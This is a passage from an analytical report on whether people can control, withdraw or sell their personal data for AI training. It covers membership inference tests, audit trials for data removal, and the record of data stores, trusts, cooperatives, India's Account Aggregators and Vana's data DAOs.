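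Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, equivalent to the chats of 250,000 people at 200,000 tokens each. The design therefore suits a cooperative rather than an individual. Maria's cooperative of 50,000 people would have to repeat its data five times to reach that total, which would make memorisation more likely. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces the full-size experts with small adapters, which might suit smaller groups. If Maria alone left, the cooperative would have to retrain its expert without her chats.

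A removable part gives a group more bargaining power. An ordinary data strike affects only future models, but a cooperative whose expert handled informal Spanish could threaten to make the current model worse immediately by withdrawing it. The threat works only if the cooperative controls the expert or can make the developer delete it. The Allen Institute has published FlexOlmo's weights, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep using every part.

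### Finding out whether a developer trained on the data

A developer can ignore a revocation with little risk if nobody can detect it. Membership inference tests are used to estimate, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular text was in its training data. Most rely on a model's tendency to predict text it was trained on slightly better than other text.

Researchers score each of these tests by how often it ranks a text from the training data above one from outside that data. This figure is called the AUC, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six published methods on open models, comparing texts a model had read before a certain point in training with texts it would read only later. On models with up to 2.8 billion weights, every AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52.

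Earlier studies got much better results, partly because they compared old Wikipedia articles with new ones and so mostly measured the age of the writing. A simple program that counted words, with no access to any AI model, could identify 94.7% of the old articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones.

Suppose Maria used one of these methods in court. On the largest model in the main comparison, the best of them caught 1.6% of the training texts at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If a judge started at even odds, a positive result would raise the probability that the developer had trained on her chats to

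1.6 / (1.6 + 1) ≈ 62%

and even this small advantage could be chance.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) built stronger tests by training many reference models to learn how including a text changes a model's predictions. The tests worked on pretrained models, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Hardly anyone outside a large laboratory could afford to repeat the procedure on a leading model.

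A cooperative could do better by combining weak evidence. Suppose it randomly splits 100,000 members into two equal groups and lets a developer read only one group's chats. Even if the AUC for a single member's chats is only 0.51, the difference between the groups' average scores would be more than five times what chance would normally produce, assuming members' scores are independent. The random split avoids the mistake made with the Wikipedia articles. Maria can't run this test alone, which gives her another reason to join.

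Planted text is a more direct check. Maria could put a random ten-digit code in her chats and later compare the probability the model assigns it with the probabilities of 999 other random codes. If the model was not trained on her chats, her code has only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so the false-alarm rate is known in advance for any model. The chance of missing real misuse is harder to predict, because the developer's data-cleaning software might delete the code, or the code might appear too few times in training for the model to learn it.

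Repetition makes training data much easier to extract. When Shi and colleagues trained a model on a small dataset for 100 passes, they could extract 60% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for the mathematics expert, which was trained for three passes. The models in Hu and colleagues' study learned every invented detail when the fine-tuning data included each one in four differently worded questions. Planted text should therefore work much better for fine-tuning than for pretraining, where a code in one person's chats may appear only once among trillions of tokens. Maria would also need access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

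Disclosure would make much of this investigation unnecessary. A developer could publish a list of digital fingerprints, one for every training document, and Maria's pod could search the list for hers. But changing even a comma would change an ordinary fingerprint, and a dishonest developer could leave documents off the list. An auditor could check the list against a training log like Abdullah X's by repeating part of the run and comparing the weights. Abdullah X cautions that weights alone can't prove that a developer never used a record, so the auditor would also have to examine the log and the data.

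### Which remedies suit which stage of training

| Remedy | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training again | Only when the developer builds its next model | Practical in monthly batches |
| Sharding (SISA) | Loses too much accuracy | Possible, but plain retraining is simpler |
| Approximate unlearning | May reduce repetition, but doesn't prove removal | A stopgap until the next retraining |
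| Answers from inside the store | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, though good for assistants that only read |
| Federated learning with noise | Unproven for leading models | Keeps the logs private, but doesn't allow withdrawal |
| Secure hardware | Difficult across thousands of chips | Could prevent copying |
| Removable parts | Workable for very large groups | Workable for groups, perhaps with small adapters |

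Maria could therefore give permission for the translation model that she can withdraw in practice, if the developer agrees to retrain the model regularly and lets someone check that it does. She has no similar option with a general model already trained on her forum posts. Pod owners should treat permission for pretraining as permanent, and consent screens should include a statement to that effect.

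A public trial could test whether developers can remove withdrawn data from a fine-tuned model. A developer would fine-tune a model on the chats of 10,000 volunteers, with a different code planted in each person's chats, and 1,000 volunteers chosen at random would then withdraw. After the developer had tried to remove their data, an independent auditor with full access to the weights would rank each of their codes against 999 random ones by how strongly the model showed signs of having learned it. If the data were gone, about one of the 1,000 codes would rank first by chance, so 50 ranking first would show that the removal had failed.

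The auditor should also try Hu and colleagues' method of checking the least likely answers, test the model again after compressing it to four bits, and repeat the trial over a year of monthly withdrawals. For pretraining, a developer would have to pass the same trial on a model of the size it sells, at a cost it would accept for every later request. Neither trial would cover copies of the old weights on other people's computers, so a developer that promises withdrawal has to keep the model on its own servers.

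## Whether past stores, trusts and cooperatives gained members and lasted

A cooperative that negotiates monthly retraining with a developer needs thousands of members and must last as long as the developer uses their data. Companies, governments and volunteers have tried to give people control of their data since the late 1990s. Most of their projects closed or stayed small, and the few that grew large offered something other than privacy.

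### The 2012 explanation for earlier failures

In *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures*, Narayanan, Barocas, Nissenbaum and two colleagues (2012) tried to explain this record, which by then covered more than a decade. They begin with the "infomediaries" of the late 1990s, companies that stored consumers' data and helped them negotiate with businesses that wanted it. Some enthusiasts thought infomediaries might make privacy laws unnecessary. Nearly all infomediaries failed within five years, including Lumeria and AllAdvantage, which monitored people's activity and paid them for the data.

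New projects with almost the same goals soon followed. In 2010 Mydex, a company that provides personal data stores, published a white paper that repeated much of what Lumeria had written a decade earlier.

The paper gives several explanations for the failures and doesn't treat any of them as decisive.

| Kind of problem | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Technical | Search and spam detection are harder without all the data in one place, and scattered systems are slower and less reliable |
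| Standards | Independent developers have to agree on every feature, while Facebook can add one within days or weeks |
| Economic | A large company spreads the cost of hosting, software and security over more users |
| Cognitive | People have to install software, make more decisions and rely on security claims they can't check |
| Social | Rules about who may open a file capture only a small part of what people mean by privacy |

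Intermediaries face a further economic problem called unravelling. Suppose five drivers deal with a car insurer through an intermediary that keeps their driving records private. Their expected claims are £200, £400, £600, £800 and £1,000 a year, so the insurer charges each of them the average, £600. The two safest drivers can save money by leaving the intermediary and showing the insurer their records. The average for the other three is now £800, so the £600 driver leaves too, followed by the £800 driver. Only the worst driver has any reason to stay, so the insurer can infer that driver's risk without seeing the records. A data union could unravel in the same way if a developer offered better terms to the members with the rarest data.

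Narayanan and colleagues also imagine what complete control over personal data would take. People would have to keep their data on a device at home, run only audited software, make their own backups and find a way to trust the hardware. Even then, they could not control copies of data they had shared, a problem that pods still have.

They suspect the most common reason for failure was that nobody stood to gain enough from running some necessary part of the system. They advise developers to start with a few features, work with regulators and offer people a benefit besides privacy, because "users rarely pick a product based on privacy alone".

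The paper is less convincing about why other intermediaries succeed. Employment agents also stand between two sides that could deal directly, and Narayanan and colleagues admit that it isn't clear why they succeeded when infomediaries did not. In a reply published in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Appendix to 'Unlikely Outcomes'*, Sonja Buchegger, a computer scientist who had worked on a decentralised social network, accepted many of the difficulties the paper describes. She disputed others, mostly because they were not specific to decentralisation. The projects since 2012 are a better test of the paper because some of them grew.

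### Solid's first decade

Tim Berners-Lee's Solid project began in about 2016 with an open standard, something Narayanan and colleagues had called necessary but insufficient. A lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since Inrupt raised about $30 million from investors in 2021.

At the July 2026 webinar, someone who had signed up for a free pod in 2018 said they lost access to it in 2020, when the service suddenly shut down. The EDM Association's panel replied that all the free pod services of 2018 were experiments for developers, and that the hosts should have said so clearly. The panel added that most hosted pods are still experimental, including those on solidcommunity.net, which the Open Data Institute now runs.

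Anyone who wants to keep ten years of chats and medical letters in a pod therefore has few hosts to choose from, unless they can run their own server. The institute wants to build a market of hosts that guarantee to keep people's data and let them move it. A group at the EDM Association plans to certify hosts and apps. The panel also suggested that banks or governments could become hosts, because people already trust them.

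The panel did not dispute that Solid had struggled with adoption for ten years, and it gave no number of users. *Improving Data Minimization through Decentralized Data Architectures* (2023) had already called adoption of personal data stores "lackluster". It proposed letting central services run privacy-protected queries across many stores, which Solid did not support. That would ease one of the technical problems in the 2012 list and might give companies a reason to want their customers to have stores.

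In 2020 Inrupt named the BBC and the health service in Greater Manchester among the first users of its server software for pods. BBC researchers built prototypes that kept people's viewing and listening history in a pod, and Greater Manchester planned a pilot for people with dementia. Neither grew into a general service for viewers or patients. The BBC can already recommend programmes from the history in its own database, so a pod has to offer the BBC or the viewer something extra to be worth adopting.

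### The data vaults of Flanders

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, went much further than a pilot in May 2023, when its minister-president, Jan Jambon, launched a government-owned data company called Athumi. The company would provide Solid-based "data vaults" that let people choose which organisations saw their data and for how long, according to Belga's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi*. Inrupt, which supplied the software, expected that all citizens would be able to get a vault as Athumi added uses. The technology magazine Computable reported that Flanders invested €20 million and wanted the company to break even by 2026.

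The plan dealt sensibly with several of the problems on the 2012 list. People would share data through itsme, an identity app already in use in Belgium, so they would not have to install anything unfamiliar. Companies would build the services and pay for them. The vaults also started with a practical task, letting job applicants send Randstad, an employment agency, a certified digital copy of their diploma. Athumi's *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), the company's first annual report, describes this as the first use of the vaults in production.

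Athumi's later progress looks excellent by the measures that the company and the government chose.

| | Organisations connected | Transactions | People with a vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the end of 2023 | 5,000 | 1 million | No target |
| Result for 2023 | 5,332 | 913,000 | No figure |
| Target for the end of 2028 | 8,000 | No target | No target |
| Reported in June 2026 | 13,396 | More than 23 million | No figure |

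The 2028 target comes from a policy note by the Flemish government (Vlaamse overheid), which uses the number of connected companies as Athumi's only performance indicator. Athumi had exceeded that target by two-thirds two and a half years before the deadline. But the first two columns also count an estate agent who looks up a house's planning record, which doesn't require a vault.

The June 2026 figures come from Athumi's *Sovereign Data Spaces* (2026), a presentation to technology executives. It puts Athumi's benefits at €86.8 million and its costs at €18.5 million. Of the benefits, it assigns €72.1 million to the private sector and €14.7 million to the public sector, with no separate line for citizens. One slide calls data pods "not a silver bullet". Others refer to pods "controlled" by the government or by the media sector, although pods were supposed to put citizens in charge. Another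 slide shows the consumer controlling both ends of the exchange.

### Where Athumi's income came from

Diependaele, the minister responsible, reports in *Beleids- en begrotingstoelichting Digitalisering en Facilitair Management* that Athumi took in €39.1 million from sales in 2024. Most of it came from two platforms unrelated to vaults, one that provides official information about properties and one that shows builders where cables and pipes are buried. The total also overstates Athumi's own income, because the company was expected to pass about €23.7 million of it on to local councils.

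Households paid Athumi €439,000, about 1% of its sales, all for property and cable information. The accounts list no separate income from vaults. The government put in €9.5 million of capital to cover investments that Athumi could not pay for from its own income. That money supported the whole company, so it doesn't show what the vaults alone cost.

New uses for the vaults came slowly. Athumi studied in 2023 whether students could use them to prove their status, and spent 2024 preparing the service. In reporting its 2024 results, itsme announced that the first joint application would launch at the end of March, nearly two years after the diploma launch. According to Diependaele, students can now prove their status in the itsme app when they start a job, rent a room or claim a discount on public transport. Athumi also ran a pilot for Dutch media companies and two projects in which patients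 used vaults to share medical questionnaires.

In October 2026, Drimble's *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026) reported that Athumi still had no vault ready after three years and tens of millions of euros. This seems to contradict the company's annual report, which described the diploma service as running in 2023. The two accounts probably describe different things. Software that sends one certified diploma to one employment agency can be a working use of vault technology without giving anyone a place to keep their chats, photographs and bank records. According to the EDM Association transcript, a participant in the Solid webinar described the Flemish pods as holding only copies. If so, they would give people little control over the originals.

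Low trust may be one reason for weak demand. The policy note from the Vlaamse overheid cites a 2023 survey in which trust in the government to handle personal data carefully had fallen to 19%. Diependaele still argues that citizens value the government's neutral role when they share data, and had Athumi connect the vaults to the government's online portal for citizens. People logged in to that portal 32.5 million times in 2024, so they do use government services online, but they may have had no reason to want a vault as well.

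Public bodies in Flanders had little need for the vaults either, because they exchange data through a central platform called MAGDA, which handled about 2.03 billion transactions in 2024. Athumi's platform for settling payments handled 547,000. The government is designing MAGDA's successor partly to supply data to its AI applications, so the main supply of official data for AI seems likely to bypass people's vaults even in Flanders.

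Athumi's property platform succeeded for reasons consistent with Narayanan and colleagues' analysis. Since January 2024 every request for official information about a property sale has had to go through it, so estate agents and notaries need it to do their work, whether or not they care about data control. They made 194,626 requests that year, and the average request took eight days.

### Data trusts in Toronto and Britain

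Data trusts have a shorter record, because the best-known proposed trusts never began operating. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a new district on the 12-acre Quayside site. Sidewalk Labs committed $50 million to the planning. Its designs included sensors in streets and buildings, and residents soon asked who would control the data.

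Sidewalk Labs proposed an independent body, later named the Urban Data Trust, to decide who could collect data in Quayside and what they could do with it. The company said in its plan that this would not legally be a trust, so its managers would not have owed residents a trustee's duty of loyalty. Residents would not have joined it, and anyone who walked through Quayside would have come under its rules. Sidewalk Labs also hoped to build services on the data.

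Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser to Sidewalk Labs in October 2018 after learning that other companies in the district would not have to remove identifying details from data as soon as they collected it. A year later Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the Urban Data Trust and leave data governance to public authorities. It abandoned the project in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

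The Quayside case is weak evidence about the trusts Delacroix and Lawrence proposed, because it lacked the members and legal duty those trusts would have. It does show that it matters who founds a trust. Many residents distrusted Sidewalk Labs before they saw the details of its trust, and a body designed by the company that wanted the data was unlikely to reassure them.

In 2019, the Open Data Institute and the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence ran three British data trust pilots with more modest aims. The pilots covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and city data in Greenwich, London. Over a few months, the institute asked organisations whether a trust would help them share data and what form it might take. The pilots produced designs and recommendations, but no working trust.

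Only the Greenwich pilot dealt much with data about ordinary residents, such as readings from sensors in their homes. In the other two, the likely members were conservation groups and food businesses. These organisations already had data, staff to manage it and a reason to pool it. An individual such as Maria Ortiz has none of these, so the pilots could not show whether people like her would join a trust.

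### Cooperatives for patients and drivers

Cooperatives have at least signed up members and managed their data. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences founded MIDATA, a non-profit health data cooperative, in 2015. People can open an account and store health records without becoming members of the cooperative, but those who join can vote on how it is run. An ethics committee reviews each research project that asks for data, and account holders then decide separately for each project whether to share theirs.

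MIDATA's best-known project was a hay fever app launched in 2018 with a hospital in Bern. Several thousand people recorded their symptoms, and researchers compared them with pollen levels. This was a good turnout for a medical study, and users got a useful diary of their symptoms in return. But a hay fever diary gives people no reason to move the rest of their data to a cooperative.

MIDATA collected new data, as the choirs did when they recorded a training dataset, so the app was useful before any hospital handed over old records.

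Driver's Seat, an American cooperative for drivers on services such as Uber and Lyft, came close to the example Hardjono and Pentland had imagined. Drivers recorded their trips and earnings in an app, which showed them their hourly earnings after expenses. The cooperative combined the records and sold the results to public bodies that wanted to know how ride-hailing affected their cities. One customer was a transport authority in San Francisco.

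The app gave drivers a benefit besides privacy, as Narayanan and colleagues recommended, and that benefit didn't depend on selling anything. The cooperative's income was less secure. A city may want a study of ride-hailing only once every few years, while an app needs repairs every time Uber changes its own. If upkeep cost $500,000 a year and a typical study sold for $50,000, the cooperative would have to sell ten studies a year to cover upkeep before it could pay its members anything. AI developers could be steadier customers, but few need records of taxi journeys.

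Neither cooperative came close to the size needed to bargain with a large AI developer, but both made decisions on their members' behalf. MIDATA's practice of having an ethics committee screen each request would be a sound way to handle requests for AI training.

### Europe's register of data intermediaries

The EU tried to help such organisations by making them more trustworthy. Under the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, companies that offer to connect people or businesses with users of their data must notify a national authority and keep the service in a separate legal entity. They may not use the data for their own purposes. These services include data cooperatives. Registered providers may display an EU label.

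Only a few dozen intermediaries had registered by November 2025, and many of them served businesses instead of individuals. That month, the European Commission proposed making registration voluntary and relaxing the requirement for a separate legal entity, reasoning that strict rules were holding back a market that had barely begun.

Compliance costs probably discouraged some small organisations, but the Data Governance Act did not solve the more basic problems of getting data and finding customers. It regulated how intermediaries treat data but did not require any platform to send them data, and as Duncan noted, people still could not delegate their data rights to an intermediary. A label certifying neutrality does little to attract customers who have no reason to use the service.

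Voluntary registration would make intermediaries cheaper to start but would weaken protection for their users. An organization negotiating with AI developers for Maria could avoid the neutrality rules by not registering, and could then take a commission from the developer. To rule this out, she would have to know about the label for registered intermediaries and look for it.

### India's Account Aggregators

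Only India has built a system of this kind that reached a mass public. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, created a licence for companies called Account Aggregators in 2016, and their network began operating in September 2021. According to the Indian government, about 112 million users, or roughly 8% of the population, had linked accounts to it by September 2025.

Suppose a shopkeeper in Pune applies for a loan. The lender requests a year of transactions through an Account Aggregator's app. The request lists the records needed, their purpose, how often the lender will fetch them and how long it will keep them. The shopkeeper chooses which bank accounts to include and approves the request. The bank encrypts the statements and sends them through the aggregator, which can't read or store them, and the lender decides on the loan. The shopkeeper can later revoke the permission, which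 stops the lender from fetching more records.

This closely resembles the process the Personal Data Portability Protocol sets out for AI companies, except that the aggregator handles permissions without holding any data. Neither system can delete copies the recipient already has, but in India the central bank supervises the lender and can punish it for breaking the rules. No comparable authority supervises a developer that has copied Maria's chats.

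Two things seem to explain why Indians used the system. The first is the supply of data. Since 2023 the Reserve Bank has required any institution it regulates that fetches data through the network to provide its own customers' data as well. Banks that might have hoarded data therefore gain more by joining than by staying out, because joining lets them see applicants' accounts at other banks. By September 2025 more than 2.2 billion accounts were ready for sharing, so a new user was likely to find their bank already connected.

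The other is the loan. The shopkeeper gets something valuable within days and doesn't need an opinion about data rights to want it. The app also saves the shopkeeper from collecting paper statements or sending the lender a bank password. Someone who sets up a pod has to do the work first and hope useful apps will follow.

A legal right to share data and a clear benefit to users have each done much less alone than together. Europeans have had a right to data portability since 2018, but most had no reason to use it. Driver's Seat offered drivers a clear benefit but had to collect the data itself. Britain's Open Banking combined the two by requiring the largest banks to share data with apps their customers chose. It passed ten million users in 2024.

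The same approach may not work for posts and chats. Bank records have similar contents everywhere, banks already had a powerful regulator, and many Indians were used to making payments and verifying their identity by phone. A rule requiring chatbot companies to supply conversations to a user's store would also need a common format and a benefit as immediate as a loan. The closest such benefit might be the ability to switch assistants without losing years of memories.

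Needing the loan also makes consent less free. If every lender asks for a year of transactions, someone who refuses may not be able to borrow, and honest borrowers who share their records make the others look risky. Narayanan and colleagues described this unravelling, which here helps the system grow. A large number of users therefore shows that a permission system is useful, but not that people could comfortably refuse.

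### What the larger projects had in common

| Project | Why data holders supplied data | What users got at once | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid pods | They had little reason to | Access to a small number of apps | No published count in 2026 |
| Flemish vaults | The government supplied certificates | An easier job application | No published count in 2026 |
| Flemish property platform | Official procedure required it | Documents needed for a sale | 194,626 requests in 2024 |
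| MIDATA's hay fever app | Users recorded new data | A symptom diary | Several thousand people |
| Account Aggregators | Lenders had to give data to get it | A faster loan decision | About 112 million users by 2025 |

The large systems asked for permission as part of something people were already trying to do, rather than making data management a separate task. A public authority also made sure that the data would be available. Narayanan and colleagues were therefore right to stress incentives and regulation. Their technical objections look less important now, since India's system moves data between many separate institutions without keeping it all in one place. But that system carries one well-defined kind of data between regulated companies, which is far easier than running a decentralised Facebook.

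None of these projects is known to have set the terms on which a developer trained a general AI model. Their permissions mostly let a named organisation read particular records for a particular task. The Dutch media pilot comes closer to training. Diependaele describes it as proof that people can have "hyper-personalised" media services without giving up control of their data. But a broadcaster could use the same viewing histories to train its recommendation software, and a viewer who agreed to better recommendations might not realise that the agreement covered training.

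Lenders face a similar temptation, because years of bank statements are ideal for training a model to predict who will repay. An Account Aggregator request names a purpose, so the Reserve Bank could require lenders to ask about training separately and forbid them to refuse a loan to anyone who says no. Training offers the shopkeeper no immediate benefit, and many people would probably decline. Their answers would be a better measure of consent than the count of 112 million users, because those users wanted a loan.

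## Whether pooled user data has won terms from AI developers

Before its foundation started the Personal Data Portability Protocol, Vana was best known for a more ambitious plan to have people pool their data, vote on who could train AI on it, and share whatever the buyers paid. In CoinDesk's *Anna Kazlauskas* (2025), Vana's co-founder Anna Kazlauskas compares these pools, called data DAOs, to a labour union. Vana is probably the most direct test so far of whether ordinary users can get terms from AI developers by acting together.

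### The Reddit Data DAO

Kazlauskas and Art Abal met in an MIT Media Lab class, where they looked for ways to let many people contribute to AI systems (Winn, *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*). They founded Vana in 2021 and had raised $20 million by April 2024. That month, soon after Reddit's licensing deal with Google became public, Vana launched the Reddit Data DAO. Members could vote to sell their data to AI companies, press Reddit to pay them, or start a rival site (The Block, *Paradigm-backed startup Vana launches DAO letting Reddit users control their personal data*).

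The size of the pool is less clear than the publicity suggests. In a July 2024 interview with The Cryptonomist, *Reddit data DAO and everything to know about Gen AI model training*, Kazlauskas said that 140,000 people had signed up in the first week. Winn writes that more than 140,000 people contributed their Reddit data. But rDataDAO's own documentation, *Tokenomics*, lists 141,000 people who expressed interest and only 21,000 who uploaded anything. The lower figure is more believable because the DAO had an incentive to report a higher one. At the end of 2025, Reddit had about 5,800 daily users for each person who had uploaded data.

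To join, a member requested an export from Reddit, encrypted it and stored it in a personal cloud account such as Google Drive. The file's location and its encryption key then went onto Vana's blockchain. The member also posted a code in their Reddit profile to prove they owned the account. Computers called validators decrypted the file, checked it and scored it (Siwei Guai Guai, 2024, *The first data DAO behind the AI era, Vana*). In Vana's later design, this check happens in secure hardware, so whoever runs the validator shouldn't be able to read the file.

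Members received tokens called RDAT, which also served as votes. The DAO gave out 20 million of them according to karma, the points Reddit users earn when others like their posts. Karma measures a post's popularity, which is a poor guide to its value for training a model, so someone who posted one very popular joke could receive more tokens than someone who had answered hundreds of questions about beekeeping.

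Accounts differ on whether a buyer gets the data itself. Kazlauskas says buyers only "rent" it and it never leaves a secure environment. Siwei Guai Guai describes validators decrypting the files, compiling them and delivering the result to the buyer. In that case the buyer could keep a copy.

### Reddit's response

Reddit accused Vana of exploiting its data export system, according to a summary on the site Best of AI. It also banned the subreddit where people discussed the DAO. But Reddit kept the export system, since privacy laws in Europe and California require it to give people their data. Reddit is not known to have offered the DAO's members any money.

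Vana hoped the DAO would grow until it affected the price Reddit could charge for data. That would be difficult because Reddit could sell the public posts of everyone on the site, including the DAO's members, and a developer with a Reddit licence had no need to buy the same posts again. The DAO could offer something extra only if it had data that Reddit kept out of its licences, most obviously private messages (Saltman, in *Reddit Sells Your Posts to Train AI. How to Make It Stop*). Private messages were therefore the best data it could bargain with, but they belonged partly to people outside the pool.

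### What the tokens were worth

If the 20 million tokens had gone equally to the 21,000 people who uploaded data, each would have received about 950. Actual shares varied with karma.

| Date | Price of one RDAT | Value of 950 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, April 2024 | $0.011 | $10 |
| Peak, within five days | $0.67 | $637 |
| November 2024 | $0.0098 | $9 |
| June 2025 | $0.0062 | $6 |
| June 2026 | $0.00076 | 72 cents |

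The first two prices come from Siwei Guai Guai, the third from AlphaGrowth's *r/DataDAO (rdat) Token Crypto Analytics & User Data* and the last two from Coinbase's *Convert r/DataDAO RDAT to United States Dollar USD*. Coinbase recorded no trading on the day of the last price, so a member might not have found a buyer. Zerion's *RData Price (RDAT)* gives an even lower price, which values all 30 million tokens at about $13,000.

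Vana says in a sponsored article, *From Data Silos to Data Sovereignty*, that early contributors earned up to $300–400. Someone who sold about 500 tokens near the peak could have made that much. But the money would have come from people speculating on the token rather than from data licensing, since a year later the DAO was still describing its first data licence as a source of "early revenue".

### Collective-1 and the vote to license Reddit data

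In March 2025 Vana and Flower Labs, which makes software for federated learning, announced Collective-1, a model planned to have 7 billion weights and use private data from more than a million people. They aimed to reach 100 million people (Raymond, in *Vana announces first Collective Owned AI model*). The companies called it the first user-owned foundation model. A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt for many tasks.

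Under the plan described in Flower (2025), each data DAO, rather than each member's device, would train the model on the pooled data and send updates to a central server. Members would then be paid according to how much data they supplied or how much it improved the model. Flower recommends secure hardware for the central server but leaves it optional for the DAOs, so a DAO's operator might be able to read its members' files.

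A month after the announcement, the Reddit Data DAO voted on whether to license some of its data for Collective-1. The proposal, r/datadao's *Approve Data License Sale to Flower AI (VRC-15 Compliant)*, promised good terms. Flower could use the data only for a set time and purpose, and the DAO would check contributors' consent, publish the agreement, and be able to revoke access. But the proposal gave no price and left payments to members for a later vote. The next steps included delivering the dataset to Flower, which is hard to reconcile with the data never leaving a secure environment.

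Holders of 4.51 million tokens voted yes and holders of about 29,000 voted no, together representing roughly 15% of all RDAT. Turnout among members is unknown because the result is a count of tokens, not people. Tokens could also be transferred, so a voter need not have contributed any data. At the June 2025 price, the winning side's tokens were worth about $28,000. A developer could in principle have bought enough votes to approve its own licence, though buying so many tokens at once would have pushed up the price.

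The DAO recognised this danger. Days later, in r/datadao's *Activate vRDAT Voting System on Vana Chain Post RDAT Migration*, members approved a plan for quadratic voting, in which

tokens needed = votes²

One person with 10,000 tokens would get 100 votes, while 100 people with 100 tokens each would get 1,000 votes in total. The plan also replaced tradable votes with ones that nobody could transfer. Its listed risks included newcomers finding the system overwhelming and large holders still colluding. The plan was to take effect only after at least half the tokens in circulation had moved to Vana's blockchain.

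The DAO promised to report what data Flower received and how much it paid, but no such report seems to be public. There also seem to be no benchmark results for Collective-1, although Flower's chief scientist predicted in Vana's announcement that it would set records in several fields.

The amount of data is another reason for doubt. Hoffmann and colleagues' work on training text suggests using about 20 tokens for each weight, or 140 billion for a model of this size. If the 21,000 people who uploaded Reddit data had each supplied 200,000 tokens, their pool would hold 4.2 billion, or 3% of that. The other DAOs had more data, but much of it was sleep, location or car readings. A useful chatbot of this size would probably also have needed a lot of public text, written by people who had no vote.

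Flower was also Vana's partner before the vote. Its licence shows that a pool can approve a use of its data, but not that it can win terms from a developer with no stake in the pool's success.

### A sale of Spotify data

The clearest sale was by Unwrapped, a data DAO on Vana that more than 18,000 Spotify users joined. They sold information about their favourite artists to Solo AI, a music company, for $55,000. Gizmodo's *Spotify Would Prefer You Didn’t Sell Your Own Data for Profit*, citing Ars Technica, reports that more than 10,000 people voted and 99.5% approved. If all the voters were members, turnout was over half, which is high for an online vote.

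Each person got about $5 in tokens, according to Gizmodo, although $55,000 divided among 18,000 people is closer to $3. Either amount is more than the $1.15 per daily user that Reddit earned from licensing and other minor sources in 2025. A small pool with unusual data can apparently get a better price per person than a platform. But $55,000 would pay for very little legal work if Solo AI broke the agreement. The Vana Foundation's announcement of the sale, *Spotify Users Vote to Sell Their Data*, mentions no limits on how the company may use the data.

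Spotify told Unwrapped's developers that they were breaking its rules, which forbid collecting and selling users' data or using Spotify content for AI models. It accepted that users may take a copy of their own data and use it as they like but, like Reddit, objected to the organisation that brought users together. A platform can allow individual exports if it can shut down any organisation that pools them.

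### From selling data to running apps

In September 2025 Vana launched an app that keeps downloading people's data from services such as Spotify, LinkedIn and Netflix and stores it under keys they control. According to Vana, the only source for these figures, more than a million people had contributed data by then and a typical member had received a few dollars (Axios, *New wallet app lets users store their own training data*). The app's launch post invited people to "start earning" points called VanaXP, but under the Vana Foundation's *VanaXP Program Terms and Conditions*, the points have no monetary value and give no ownership of anything.

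Vana's user numbers have grown slowly by its own account. It claimed 1.1 million users on its website in April 2024, and the August 2026 announcement of its new standard, on LF Decentralized Trust's site, listed a community of more than 1.5 million. That is growth of about 36% in 28 months, but in March 2025 Vana had planned to increase participation tenfold by the end of that year. The two counts may not measure the same thing, and nobody outside Vana seems to have checked how many of these people shared data for training.

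The company has since put more effort into apps that read a person's data than into pools that sell it. The Vana Foundation's *From the Foundation*, an index of its blog, describes a 2026 contest in which developers built 43 apps and 18,000 people brought their own data. The index has no title about a sale to a major AI developer or the release of Collective-1. This is only weak evidence that neither happened, since the index has no title about the Spotify sale either. Still, a company that had signed OpenAI or Google would surely have wanted people to know.

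### The members' consent, and everyone else's

Vana's main strength is that joining is voluntary. Nobody has to join a pool to use Reddit or Spotify, and members agree to share their data before anyone trains on it. Members have much less control over data outside the pool, because Reddit keeps the originals and can go on licensing public posts whatever they decide.

Members may also have misunderstood what they were getting. Kazlauskas and Winn both describe contributors as owners of the models trained on their data, but rDataDAO's white paper says the RDAT token gives no ownership, right to profits or financial return. Someone who uploaded their messages to own part of an AI model could easily have missed that disclaimer.

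It is also unclear who would enforce a licence. The Vana Foundation's *Privacy Policy* (2026) does not cover data pools, which the foundation says it does not control, and directs complaints to the pools themselves. The Reddit pool says it has no central authority. If Flower kept the data after its licence ended, a member would first have to work out who could sue. Withdrawal also has its usual limit, because the DAO could revoke Flower's access but the proposal did not require Flower to retrain the model.

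People who never joined are in a worse position. Winn reports that the Reddit exports contained messages as well as posts. Suppose Ann wrote to her brother Bob on Reddit about her heart condition, and Bob uploads his export. The pool then has Ann's message, and Bob gets the tokens and can vote on who may train on it. Ann may never find out. In Nissenbaum's terms, a confidential message between siblings has become goods for sale, with consent from Bob when it was needed from Ann.

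Checking data in secure hardware does not protect Ann, because it confirms only that the file is genuine and the account is Bob's. A pool could delete every message written by someone else before accepting an export, but Bob's replies would remain, as they would in a group chat, and the pool would lose much of what makes private conversations valuable for training.

### The First International Data Union

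Nesta describes another organisation, the First International Data Union (FIDU), which began after OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory of past conversations in 2025. FIDU aims to keep the intimate knowledge such a memory holds about its members under their control and manage it according to their values. Nesta gives no membership figures and mentions no agreement with a developer, so FIDU's results are hard to judge.

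Both organisations face what Nesta calls the cold-start problem. Nesta compares building data unions to moving British traffic to the right-hand side of the road by asking each driver to switch independently. Vana issued tokens to give people a reason to join before there were any buyers, but those who came for the tokens had little reason to stay once RDAT was worth less than a dollar. A union that relies on shared values would avoid that problem but would probably grow more slowly.

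### A contract or refusal that would count as success

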